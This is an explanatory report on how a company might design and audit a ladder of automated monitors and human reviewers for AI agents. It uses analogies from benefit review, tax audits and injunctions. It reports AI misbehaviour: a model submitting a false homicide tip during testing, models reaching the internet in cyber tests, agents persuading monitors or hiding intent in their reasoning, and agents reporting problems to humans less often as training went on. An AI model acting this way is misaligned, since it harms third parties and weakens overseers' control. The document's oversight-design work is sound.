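Blocks that nobody appealed take fairly few reviews to check because so many of them are wrong. In the worked example, 91% of blocks are wrongful, and reviewing a random sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. Actions that the monitor passed are much harder to check because only about one in 11,700 is harmful, and hardly anyone has a reason to report it.

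### Why wrongful passes go unreported

Neither the agent nor its user has much reason to contest a wrongful pass, and the person harmed may not know about it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long a wrongful pass can go unnoticed. During a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might know something about a case. Fortune reports that the site's records listed the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the test, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

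The spam filter prevented most of the harm, but it also kept the police from seeing the tip and complaining about it. The victim's family had no way of knowing about it either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of behaviour the company had observed, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. A detective could have spent days on a more believable tip without ever learning that a machine had written it.

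A company could make complaints more likely by having its agents identify themselves and give an address for objections on every form they submit. But that helps only when a recipient reads the form and notices a problem. To find other problems, the company has to check passed actions itself.

### Reviewing benefits before paying them

Benefit agencies have the same problem, because people who wrongly receive disability benefits have no reason to appeal and taxpayers don't know about individual cases. In the United States, state agencies make most of the first decisions on disability claims. Federal law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of their disability insurance awards before payment starts and, as far as possible, to choose the awards most likely to be wrong.

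The timing of a review matters because an award can last for years. Suppose awards are worth $1,500 a month for ten years, and one in 50 of those under review is wrong. Reviews that catch every error before the first payment save an average of $3,600 per award reviewed. A later review saves nothing if the agency can't take the award back.

In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw criticizes how Social Security checked awards made after a hearing. To avoid delaying decisions, the agency put off the checks until it was too late to correct a wrongful award, and its reviewers noted only relatively clear errors.

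Social Security's Appeals Council can also review hearing decisions that nobody has appealed, chosen at random or by type. According to ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, the council completed 7,074 random reviews in the 2012 financial year but had not done targeted reviews in recent years. Random reviews are good for estimating how common errors are, but targeted reviews find more errors for the same work if the agency has some idea which decisions are likely to be wrong.

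For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to pre-payment review is to hold an action that the monitor has passed until a person has checked it. That could be worthwhile for a few kinds of irreversible action, such as large payments to new recipients, because a later audit can improve the monitor but can't recover the money.

### Fifteen years of quality review at the veterans' board

Reviewing a sample of decisions helps only if the reviewers look for the right errors and someone corrects what they find. A programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, seems to have failed to do both. For nearly 15 years, a team of staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

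Chance determined which drafts the team reviewed, so *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases as if in a randomised trial, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board, or on how often that court reversed the Board. The large number of cases made the estimates precise, so the study would probably have detected a large benefit.

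The Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions in which the team had found no error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

As with disability appeals, some of this gap could arise because people choose which decisions to appeal and because some decisions were right but poorly explained. Both factors affect reviewed and unreviewed cases alike, so they don't explain why the reviews made no difference. A simpler explanation is that a team can't prevent many reversals if it finds fault with only 5–9% of drafts and the court objects to most of the decisions it sees.

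Ho and colleagues argue that the team found so little because the programme was meant both to correct errors and to produce the accuracy score by which outsiders judged the Board. These purposes conflicted, since each error the team recorded lowered the score. Ames, who had been in charge of the reviews, and colleagues including Handan-Nader conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to appear accurate to overseers, above all Congress.

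Much of this design was still in place at the time of *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and both their chief and a majority of the team had to agree. The judge could still leave the error uncorrected, and the Board didn't monitor whether errors were fixed. The Board reported an accuracy of 87.5% in the 2021 fiscal year for cases under its newer appeal rules. Over three years, the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

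GAO also wanted the Board to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, but the Board disagreed. Two decades earlier, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had noted that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. An audit that counts only undebatable errors can't detect such differences. The Board has accepted other advice, and GAO says the Board is developing a monthly report to show judges which of their decisions the court has returned.

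The study evaluated the reviews by appeals and reversals, but veterans who win have no reason to appeal. It therefore can't show whether the reviews caught any wrongful awards, which are the Board's equivalent of wrongful passes.

A company could avoid the Board's main mistake by having someone other than the monitor's engineers decide what counts as a harmful pass. Auditors should say what they would have decided themselves, not whether the monitor was undeniably wrong. A second auditor could recheck some of the actions the first found harmless, and planted test cases would show how much harm the auditors overlook.

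### What a clean audit proves

If the company set aside 20 of its 100 daily reviews for random audits of passed actions, it would find a harmful one roughly every 590 days. It would have a 54% chance of finding none in the first year.

Finding nothing still provides some information. If a share p of passed actions are harmful, the chance that n random audits all come up clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

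(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the 99,559 actions that the company's monitor passes each day.

| Clean audits in a row | Time needed at 20 a day | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful passes a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 days | 3% | 2,990 |
| 600 | 30 days | 0.5% | 498 |
| 7,300 | 1 year | 0.041% | 41 |
| 35,100 | 4.8 years | 0.0085% | 8.5 |

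A week of clean audits is enough to rule out a disastrous monitor. But even a clean year is consistent with the monitor passing 41 harmful actions a day, almost five times the number in the example. If the audits find one harmful action in the year, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 65 a day.

These limits assume that auditors recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only a share h, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (h × n). If they recognise 13.6% of harmful actions, a year of audits that found no harmful actions would be consistent with about 300 harmful actions passing each day.

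The veterans' board needs far fewer audits than the company because its errors are common. Under its older rules, it samples about 137 cases a month, enough to estimate an accuracy rate near 90% to within five percentage points, or half the error rate. The company would need about 180,000 audits to estimate its rate of harmful passes with the same relative precision, which would take almost 25 years at 20 audits a day.

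Random audits also prevent very little harm directly. Under the losses assumed earlier, a careful reviewer who audits a passed action before it runs prevents, on average, a loss equal to about 0.004 wrongful blocks. Reviewing an average flag under allow-by-default is worth about 4.5 wrongful blocks, or about a thousand times as much. The company should therefore use random audits to measure how well its monitor works, and do only as many as that measurement justifies.

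### Auditing some actions more than others

A company can find harmful actions that its monitor missed sooner by auditing the groups of actions most likely to contain them. If the monitor works in two stages, like auto mode's, the company can start with actions that the filter flags and the reasoning stage then clears. On the figures used earlier, there are about 8,100 of these each day, and 5.2 of them are harmful, or about one in 1,560. The filter immediately passes about 91,460 other actions, of which 3.3 are harmful, or about one in 27,700.

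The next table shows the results of dividing the company's 20 daily audits between these groups in different ways. The last column gives the standard error of the company's estimate of harmful passes after a year. The true number is 8.5 a day.

| Audits of cleared actions | Audits of immediately passed actions | Average days between finds | Standard error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (pure random sampling) | 18.4 | 590 | 10.8 |
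| 5 | 15 | 270 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 150 | 9.7 |
| 15 | 5 | 100 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | No overall estimate |

An even split finds harm about four times as fast as random sampling and gives a slightly better estimate. Shifting more checks to the cleared actions finds more harm but makes the estimate worse, because the company then learns too little about the much larger group. No split gives a good estimate within a year, since even the smallest standard error is about as large as the number being estimated.

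After sampling unevenly, the company has to weight its results to reflect how likely each action was to be audited:

estimated harmful passes = the sum, over the harmful actions found, of 1 ÷ chance of audit

With the even split, a cleared action has a 10 in 8,100 chance of being audited, so each harmful one that auditors find represents about 810. If they find two in a year and none among the immediately passed actions, the estimate is 1,620 a year, or 4.4 a day. Without this weighting, two harmful actions in 7,300 audits would suggest 27 a day. The estimate is very unstable because finding a single harmful action among those passed immediately would add about 9,150 a year, or 25 a day.

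The method fails for any action with no chance of audit, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody has checked. The company should keep auditing a few actions that appear completely safe. A monitor gives low scores to the kinds of harm it doesn't recognise, so these audits could also reveal its unknown weaknesses.

Stakes matter as well as suspicion. If L is the loss from a harmful action, as before, the standard rule for estimating total losses from rare harm is:

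audits of a group ∝ number of actions × L × √(share that are harmful)

When L is the same for both groups, this gives about 5 and 15 audits, the split with the smallest standard error in the table. If harm among the cleared actions were ten times as severe, the split would be about 16 and 4. The company has to guess the shares at first but can update them as results come in.

The US Internal Revenue Service aims most of its audits at tax returns that seem likely to understate what the taxpayer owes. Under its National Research Program, it also audits a random sample of returns, with some kinds sampled more heavily than others. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall and to update the formula that selects returns for targeted audits. With targeted audits alone, it would learn little about returns that the formula had wrongly rated as safe.

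Peter Henderson and co-authors, including Ho from the veterans' study, worked with the IRS on using one set of audits for both purposes. Their paper, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, proposes grouping returns by how much underpaid tax a model predicts, auditing the groups with the highest predictions more heavily, and leaving every return some chance of selection. Weighting the results then gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population. In tests on IRS data, this approach found about as much unpaid tax as the methods they compared it with. The company in the example has a harder problem, because harmful passes are far rarer than underpaid tax.

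People can't find extremely rare harm by sampling alone. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, the company identified a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. This led the company to scan 481 million transcripts, which turned up nothing else as serious.

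If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample of 141,000 from the 481 million would have had about a one in 850 chance of including at least one of the four. The targeted search did far better, but it missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some of the relevant transcripts. An auditor should therefore check that the list they sample from is complete, for example by comparing it with network records that someone else keeps.

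### Keeping audits unpredictable

Taxpayers change what they report if they think an audit is likely, and the teams that run a company's agents may also change their behaviour if they expect a review. If they do, the way an overseer picks cases affects how many violations occur. Game theorists study this with a simple model called an inspection game.

Suppose a company requires each team to get the owner's agreement before its agent changes shared records. Skipping this step saves the team two hours. If an audit catches the violation, undoing and repeating the work leaves the team 18 hours worse off. The company spends one hour on an audit and loses five hours to an uncaught violation. The table gives the results in hours.

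| | Company audits | Company doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Team asks the owner | Team 0, company −1 | Team 0, company 0 |
| Team skips the step | Team −18, company −1 | Team +2, company −5 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the company always audits, the team asks every time, and the audits are a waste. If the company therefore stops auditing, the team starts skipping the step, and audits become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The company audits with a probability q that makes the team indifferent, and the team skips the step with a probability s that makes the company indifferent:

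2 × (1 − q) − 18 × q = 0, so q = 10%

−1 = −5 × s, so s = 20%

In this outcome the team breaks the rule a fifth of the time, and the company loses an average of one hour per case. The company does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 11% of cases at random, the team loses an average of 0.2 hours by skipping the step. The team therefore always asks, and the company spends only 0.11 hours per case. The main difficulty is continuing to audit after months of finding nothing.

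The company can publish the audit rate but not which cases it will pick. If it audited every ninth case in order, the rate would still be 11%, but a team that knew the pattern could ask the owner only in those cases and pass every audit. The rule of three would then be useless, because the audited cases would no longer be representative. It is safest to draw the cases at random after the team has acted.

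Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this kind of analysis to many people making different claims. The "agents" in their title are people or firms that report facts about themselves, such as applicants for a US benefit that is open only to those with less than $2,000 in countable assets. An overseer announces how likely it is to audit each type of report. Applicants then decide what to report, and if more than one stable outcome is possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the overseer. For a false report:

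expected gain = payment − chance of audit × penalty

In the paper's numerical example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. Someone entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4p from claiming the higher payment, where p is the chance of an audit, so they do better by being honest when p is above 25%. If the overseer audits 24% of the higher claims, everyone claims the higher payment and the overseer's average benefit is 0.24 per applicant. At 26%, everyone is honest and the benefit is 1.87. An overseer who audits slightly too few claims therefore loses most of the benefit.

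With more types of report, the same logic determines how to divide the audits. To keep the gain from any false report down to some level u, the overseer needs:

chance of audit = (payment − u) ÷ penalty

Claims for larger payments therefore need more audits, unless the penalties also rise. If a third type of claim paid 3 and also carried a penalty of 4, keeping u below 1 would require auditing more than half of those claims, compared with a quarter of the claims for 2. Otherwise, dishonest applicants would all switch to the type of claim where lying pays best.

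Das and colleagues give an efficient method for calculating nearly optimal audit rates. They also show that the best policy may let some applicants lie, because deterring them would cost more than it saves. If each audit has a cost but the number of audits is not capped, and penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments, an overseer gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the reports. Raising penalties or making audits cheaper never makes the overseer worse off.

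With a fixed budget, the overseer must also be able to carry out more than 250 audits in the numerical example with 1,000 applicants. Otherwise, everyone might claim the higher payment. If everyone is honest, only 500 people claim it, and auditing just over a quarter of them takes about 125 audits. The overseer then uses only about half of its audit capacity, but needs the rest in reserve to make the threat of an audit credible.

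The model assumes that an audit always exposes a false report. If auditors recognise only a share h of false reports, the 25% threshold rises to 25% ÷ h. That is about 26% with the careful reviewer and 184% with a reviewer who recognises 13.6% of them, so with the latter even auditing every claim would not make honesty the better choice.

These results apply more directly to the people who set up and instruct AI agents than to the agents. An agent may have no information about the audit rate, and audits can influence it only through something like later training or the permissions it receives. Random selection is still a sensible precaution because it requires almost no extra resources and produces the representative sample the company needs to measure how well its monitor works.

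However, spreading 20 audits over all passed actions would deter almost nobody. Each action would have about a one in 5,000 chance of being audited, so skipping the step to save two hours would be worth the risk unless getting caught set the team back about 10,000 hours. If the company audited only changes to shared records, 20 audits could maintain the 11% rate for about 180 such changes a day.

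## What happens while an action waits and what the reviewer is shown

An audit usually looks at an action after it has run. If a reviewer must decide before the action runs, the company needs a rule for what happens while it waits. Holding the action delays work that may be harmless, but letting it run can make the review pointless.

### Deciding before anyone knows who is right

Courts have this problem when a case will take months and one side could do lasting damage before it ends. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which orders a party to do something, or stop doing it, until the trial is over. (A stay, which suspends an order during an appeal, has its own test but raises the same question.)

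Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced the judge's choice to a formula. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and the distributor wanted the contract kept alive until trial. Posner, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, reasoned that either ruling might turn out to be wrong, so the judge should choose the one whose mistake has the lower expected cost. Let P be the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Then:

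grant the injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

A plaintiff with only a 40% chance of winning should therefore get the injunction if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it. Lawyers call this the Leubsdorf–Posner formula, partly after the law professor John Leubsdorf, who set out the reasoning in 1978.

Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that the final judgment can't remedy. The distributor was holding staplers estimated to be worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Damages would normally cover a loss on that stock, but the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't pay them. The distributor, by contrast, had posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction proved mistaken.

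For an agent's action, the same rule becomes:

hold the action if p × L > (1 − p) × D

In this rule, p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the irreversible loss if a harmful action runs immediately, and D is the loss from delaying a harmless one. The table applies the rule to three actions, each with a 9.4% chance of harm (the average for flagged actions) and a 20-minute wait for a reviewer. The losses are assumptions, measured in minutes of work.

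| Action | Loss nobody can undo (L) | Expected cost of letting it run | Expected cost of holding it | Hold if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | 2 | 0.2 | 18 | 91% |
| Change to a shared server's settings | 180 | 17 | 18 | 10% |
| Transfer of customer data to an outside address | 5,000 | 470 | 18 | 0.4% |

The edit should run before review, because anyone can restore the old file in two minutes. The data transfer should wait, because a reviewer who objects later can't undo the disclosure. It is harder to decide whether the settings change should wait.

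Posner presented the formula as a distillation of the factors that judges already weighed, but it has had critics from the start. In *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Will complained that the court had devised a new method while claiming only to review the old one. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, accepts that the formula captures how the factors interact, but quotes the legal scholar Douglas Laycock's objection that each factor covers a range of possible developments and can't be a single number.

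Bray argues that judges give too much weight to their early guess about who will win, and that they can predict harm more reliably. In a logging dispute that Bray cites, both sides agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged without an injunction, but the legal merits were much harder to judge quickly. Bray would have judges use the merits mainly to reject requests that raise no serious question, and otherwise focus on irreparable harm.

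That advice suits a company whose monitor gives no score. The company may not know whether a flagged transfer has a 2% or a 20% chance of being harmful, but both are far above the 0.4% threshold, so it holds the transfer. The estimate of p matters only when p is close to the threshold, as with the settings change. For most actions, the company can decide whether to hold or run them from the type of action alone.

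The harness can also make an action easier to reverse. Bray describes a "no-injunction bond", in which a defendant guarantees to cover the plaintiff's losses, removing the need for an injunction. A backup can serve the same purpose for an agent's action. If the harness saves a copy of the remote branches before the agent deletes them, L shrinks to the effort of restoring them, and the deletion may not need to wait for review. No similar safeguard exists for data that has left the company, but the harness can hold only the transfer and let the agent continue with the rest of the task.

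The calculation should also include harm to outsiders. Posner would add it to whichever side of the formula it falls on. Bray warns that courts tend to neglect this harm because the parties write the arguments. A reviewer who hears only from the agent and its user could neglect it for the same reason.

### When no reviewer answers

The loss from holding an action usually grows with the wait. If each minute of delay to the data transfer wastes a minute of work, then after a little under nine hours the expected loss from holding it exceeds the expected loss from letting it run.

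When deciding whether to release the transfer at that point, the company should count only the remaining wait, because the delay so far is lost either way. If a reviewer starts work in half an hour, D is 30 minutes and the transfer should still wait. The loss from delay also stops growing once the agent or its user finds another way to do the job. If that takes an hour of extra work, D never exceeds 60 minutes, and holding the transfer is right whenever its chance of harm is above 1.2%.

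A time limit therefore needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the action is cancelled, the policy is block-by-default. If the action goes ahead, the policy is allow-by-default with a delay. In the worked example, about 341 flagged actions a day would then go ahead unreviewed, and the number would rise when reviewers were busiest. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that motivate AI safety research.

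The rule for unanswered flags should depend on the type of action. If a flagged edit is reversible, the system can release it and keep a record that lets someone undo it. If the action is an irreversible transfer, the request should expire and return to the agent marked as unreviewed. Some actions are harmless in themselves but cause lasting damage if delayed, such as a payment with a legal deadline, and these need a second reviewer on call. If two engineers each have an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, and their absences are unrelated, contacting the second when the first doesn't answer raises the chance of an answer to 96%. At three in the morning their absences are probably related, so the second engineer would help less.

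Bray also recommends time limits for injunctions, though for a different reason, which is that a court learns more as a case goes on. Bray would have judges issue more orders that expire and ask the parties to name in advance the events that should prompt the court to reconsider an order. A hold on an agent's action could likewise end early if the data's owner confirms that the recipient is allowed to have it.

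Claude Code and Codex both block an action that gets no verdict, but they treat it differently from one that was refused. OpenAI has Codex tell the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. In Claude Code, an action that the monitor failed to judge doesn't appear in the user's list of recently blocked actions, according to Anthropic. Counting timeouts as refusals would make the monitor look stricter than it is, and agents might abandon good approaches because a server was slow.

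### What a refused agent may do

After a refusal, an agent can give up, try something safer, try the same thing in another form, or ask for help. Claude Code and Codex both push it towards the safer alternative. Claude Code tells the agent not to route around the block. In most sessions, the reason it gives now names only the rule that the action broke. Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to stop and ask the user if it can't find a materially safer way. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

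Each new attempt also gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three different harmful attempts will get at least one through 43% of the time. Both products therefore limit the number of refusals.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive refusals | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
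| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user about further actions | Codex stops the turn |

False alarms on one task are usually related. For example, if the monitor doesn't know that a server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor is missing this kind of context. Unrelated false alarms would almost never reach the limit of three blocks in a row. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, they would do so about once in 16 million sets of three actions. Reaching the limit is therefore good evidence that something needs a person's attention, but it doesn't show whether the monitor or the agent is at fault.

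Claude Code's overall limit counts refusals across the whole session, so at a 0.4% refusal rate a harmless session would reach 20 after about 5,000 actions. Codex's count drops old refusals, so it reaches its limit only when the recent refusal rate is high. Ten refusals in 50 reviews is about 20 times the rate in OpenAI's snapshot.

Some sessions have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This keeps a false alarm from ending a long job. However, a series of refusals that a user would have seen in an ordinary session may now go unseen, so a company that runs agents unattended should send such a series to its own reviewers.

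Users can also overrule a refusal. In Codex, the user selects an action from a list of up to ten recent refusals, and the agent may retry that exact action once. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, users can approve a blocked action from a list so that the agent may retry it, or give permission in the conversation, although some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes there.

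### What the automated reviewers see

The two products give their reviewers different evidence.

| Material | Auto mode's monitor | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | No | The relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
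| Further facts | Some, collected by Claude Code | Read-only checks, which it seldom makes |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It hides tool results because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the monitor did worse on its test of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and less influenced by the agent's framing. It doesn't say how much worse the monitor did, and because it added both at once, it's unclear how much of the drop came from persuasion and how much from length.

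Hiding more information doesn't always help. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Hiding results prevents the monitor from tracing where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Codex's reviewer could find the lookup in the transcript. OpenAI hasn't published a test of its reviewer with and without this material, so it is unclear whether the extra context outweighs the risk of persuasion in Codex.

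Neither reviewer reads the agent's hidden reasoning. That reasoning could reveal a harmful intention behind an ordinary command, but *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to.

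### What to show a person

A company has to make the same choice for its human reviewers. Suppose that reviewers who read the agent's explanation release 95% of harmless actions instead of 85%, but also release 10% of harmful actions instead of 5%. If the company blocks flagged actions by default and considers a harmful release 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, it should show the explanation only on flags with less than about a 4% chance of harm. On its average flag, showing the explanation would reduce the value of a review by about a quarter. These percentages are invented, but the company could measure its own by planting test cases and showing the explanation on a random half of them.

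Using facts that the agent didn't write avoids much of this conflict. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs its own check for such work and gives the monitor the result. The isolated test runs by Wu and colleagues also provided facts of this kind, as did the organised accounts that helped volunteers refuse more unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

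A reviewer could therefore read the user's request, the exact command, and facts collected by the harness, then write down a provisional decision before reading the agent's explanation. If the explanation mentions something that would change the decision, such as a colleague's permission, the reviewer should check that claim before relying on it. The company would also learn how often explanations change decisions and, for planted cases, whether those changes were for the better.

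### Fresh review or deference

A reviewer can either decide a case afresh or defer to the monitor unless it is clearly wrong. Posner gives reasons for appeal judges to defer to a judge who granted a preliminary injunction. That judge had to act in a hurry and weigh things that are hard to measure, but had dealt with the parties and witnesses in person and might have "a feel for the facts" that appeal judges can't get from a transcript. Appeal judges therefore need a strong conviction that the decision went beyond the permissible bounds before they reverse it.

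Most of that argument doesn't hold for a monitor. A monitor also acts in haste, but it does so without meeting anyone involved, and often with less evidence than a reviewer who can ask the user or look up who owns a branch. When the reviewer has more evidence, they should make a fresh decision.

The weight the flag deserves also depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose a reviewer looks at an average flag, with a 9.4% chance of harm, and thinks the action is harmless. With the same costs as before, releasing the action is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of harm is below about 2%.

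| Reviewer | Harmful actions recognised | Chance of harm after the reviewer finds the action harmless | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0.5% | Release |
| Weaker | 13.6% | 8.6% | Keep blocked |

The careful reviewer's opinion is strong evidence, but the weaker reviewer's opinion hardly changes the odds. A company can't know which standard to give its reviewers until it has measured their accuracy. Telling a weak reviewer to defer reduces the damage, but it is better to give that reviewer more time and evidence, or to use a different reviewer.

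Reviewers who make a fresh decision can still defer to the hold without meaning to. Bray describes a "lock-in" effect, in which a judge who has announced an early view of a case becomes slower to change it. An engineer who put a hold on an action might similarly look for reasons to justify it, so someone else should make the final decision if possible. The record should also give the reason for the hold as "irreversible" instead of "probably harmful", because the hold didn't depend on a finding of harm.

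### One action or every action like it

When a reviewer releases an action, the approval can cover only that action or all similar ones from then on. In Codex, an override covers only the approved action, not similar ones later. In Claude Code, a user's permission also covers one action unless they make it standing, and users can write a rule to allow a routine command without approving it each time. Preliminary injunctions under US law are similarly narrow, since they don't settle any point of fact or law for the rest of the case.

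Interrupted users have a strong reason to write such rules and often make them too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", though such a command can run almost any program. OpenAI recommends rules for precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, and warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to enforce.

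Releasing one action can also unintentionally permit later ones. In some of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor treated the approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the current one. Restrictions can be lost by accident too. Claude Code's monitor rereads the conversation at each check to find limits the user has set, such as "don't push", so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

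A mistaken release does far more damage if it becomes a rule. Suppose a reviewer wrongly releases one command and someone turns that decision into a rule covering 400 actions a day. If those actions are as safe as the company's average, with one in 2,000 harmful, then without the rule the monitor would have stopped about 15 harmful actions over 90 days and blocked about 144 harmless ones. If one harmful action does as much damage as 50 wrongful blocks, the rule does as much damage as about 750 wrongful blocks in order to avoid 144.

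On these figures, leaving aside the reviewers' time, a rule is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of the actions it covers is harmful. That is hard to establish from experience, because by the rule of three the company would need about 31,000 audits in a row without finding harm. The case for a rule therefore has to rest mostly on what the command can do. A rule that covers running a project's own tests in a sandbox might qualify, but one that covers a whole programming language wouldn't.

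The company would also be slow to notice a rule that wrongly allows actions. Users complain within hours when a new rule wrongly blocks something, but actions that a rule allows skip the monitor, so only an audit can find the mistakes. Reviewers should therefore be free to release single actions, but any release that becomes a rule should need a second person's approval and an expiry date. Before adopting the rule, the company could also test it on past flags to see which confirmed harmful actions it would have let through.

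### Letting agents raise concerns

Refusals and appeals start with something the monitor did, but an agent may also notice a problem that no monitor has flagged, such as another agent doing damage or an instruction that seems to come from an attacker. The company could let agents file a report that pauses the action and goes to a reviewer outside the task.

Agents may not use such a channel even when they recognise a problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested groups of agents in simulated safety scenarios at successive stages of training. The agents recognised the problem at a high rate in every scenario, and they kept refusing when other agents pressed them to join an attack. But they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. Reporting recovered later in one scenario and stayed low in others. In one of the scenarios where it stayed low, the agents considered alerting the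 evaluations team in their reasoning in 97–100% of runs up to step 180 of training, but in only 70% by step 200.

The paper suggests that the agents may have lacked a way to report problems externally or a reward for doing so, but its experiments don't isolate the cause, so they don't show that adding a reporting channel would restore reporting. A formal tool for stopping was available in at least one scenario, and agents used it once. The scenarios were also simulated, and an agent doing real work might behave differently.

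Current products may, in smaller ways, discourage agents from raising doubts. Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This reduces interruptions, but asking the user is the simplest way for an agent to raise a doubt. A company could let agents add these questions to the review queue and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answers.

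Reports and flags would share the same 100 reviews a day. Under allow-by-default, if the potential losses are similar, reviewing a report is more useful than reviewing an average flag when more than 9.4% of reports reveal real harm. The company can estimate this share by reviewing a random sample of reports. To learn how much goes unreported, it could plant known problems in agents' work and count how many get reported.

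## A complete ladder worked through with numbers

The company has 100 reviews a day to divide among appeals, audits, planted test cases and agents' own reports. The best split depends on how many blocks are still in dispute after the lower-effort rungs of the ladder.

### The seven rungs

This ladder blocks flagged actions by default. The filter and the reasoning monitor have the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode. The traffic and time limits are assumptions.

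| Rung | Input per day | Decision rule | Output | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rules | Every action | Allow listed harmless actions and refuse forbidden ones | The remaining 100,000 go to the filter | Immediate |
| 2. Fast filter | 100,000 | Block if in doubt | 91,458 run, 8,542 go up | 2 seconds, then goes up |
| 3. Reasoning monitor | 8,542 | Block unless harmless or clearly authorised | 8,101 run, 441 stay blocked | 30 seconds, then stays blocked |
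| 4. Agent's search for a safer path | 441 | Try a safer method, and stop after three refusals in a row | 252 solved, 189 appealed | 10 minutes, then the user is told |
| 5. Automated look at appeals | 189 | Collect facts, merge duplicates, pick out high stakes | A case file for each appeal | 2 minutes, then goes up without a file |
| 6. Human reviewer | 100 | Release if the remaining chance of harm is below about 2% | One release, or the block stands | 4 hours, then expires unreviewed |
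| 7. Senior panel | About 2 | Release only if both members agree | One release, or the block stands | 1 working day, then stays blocked |

The fixed rules can block actions as well as allow them. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add rules that users can't override.

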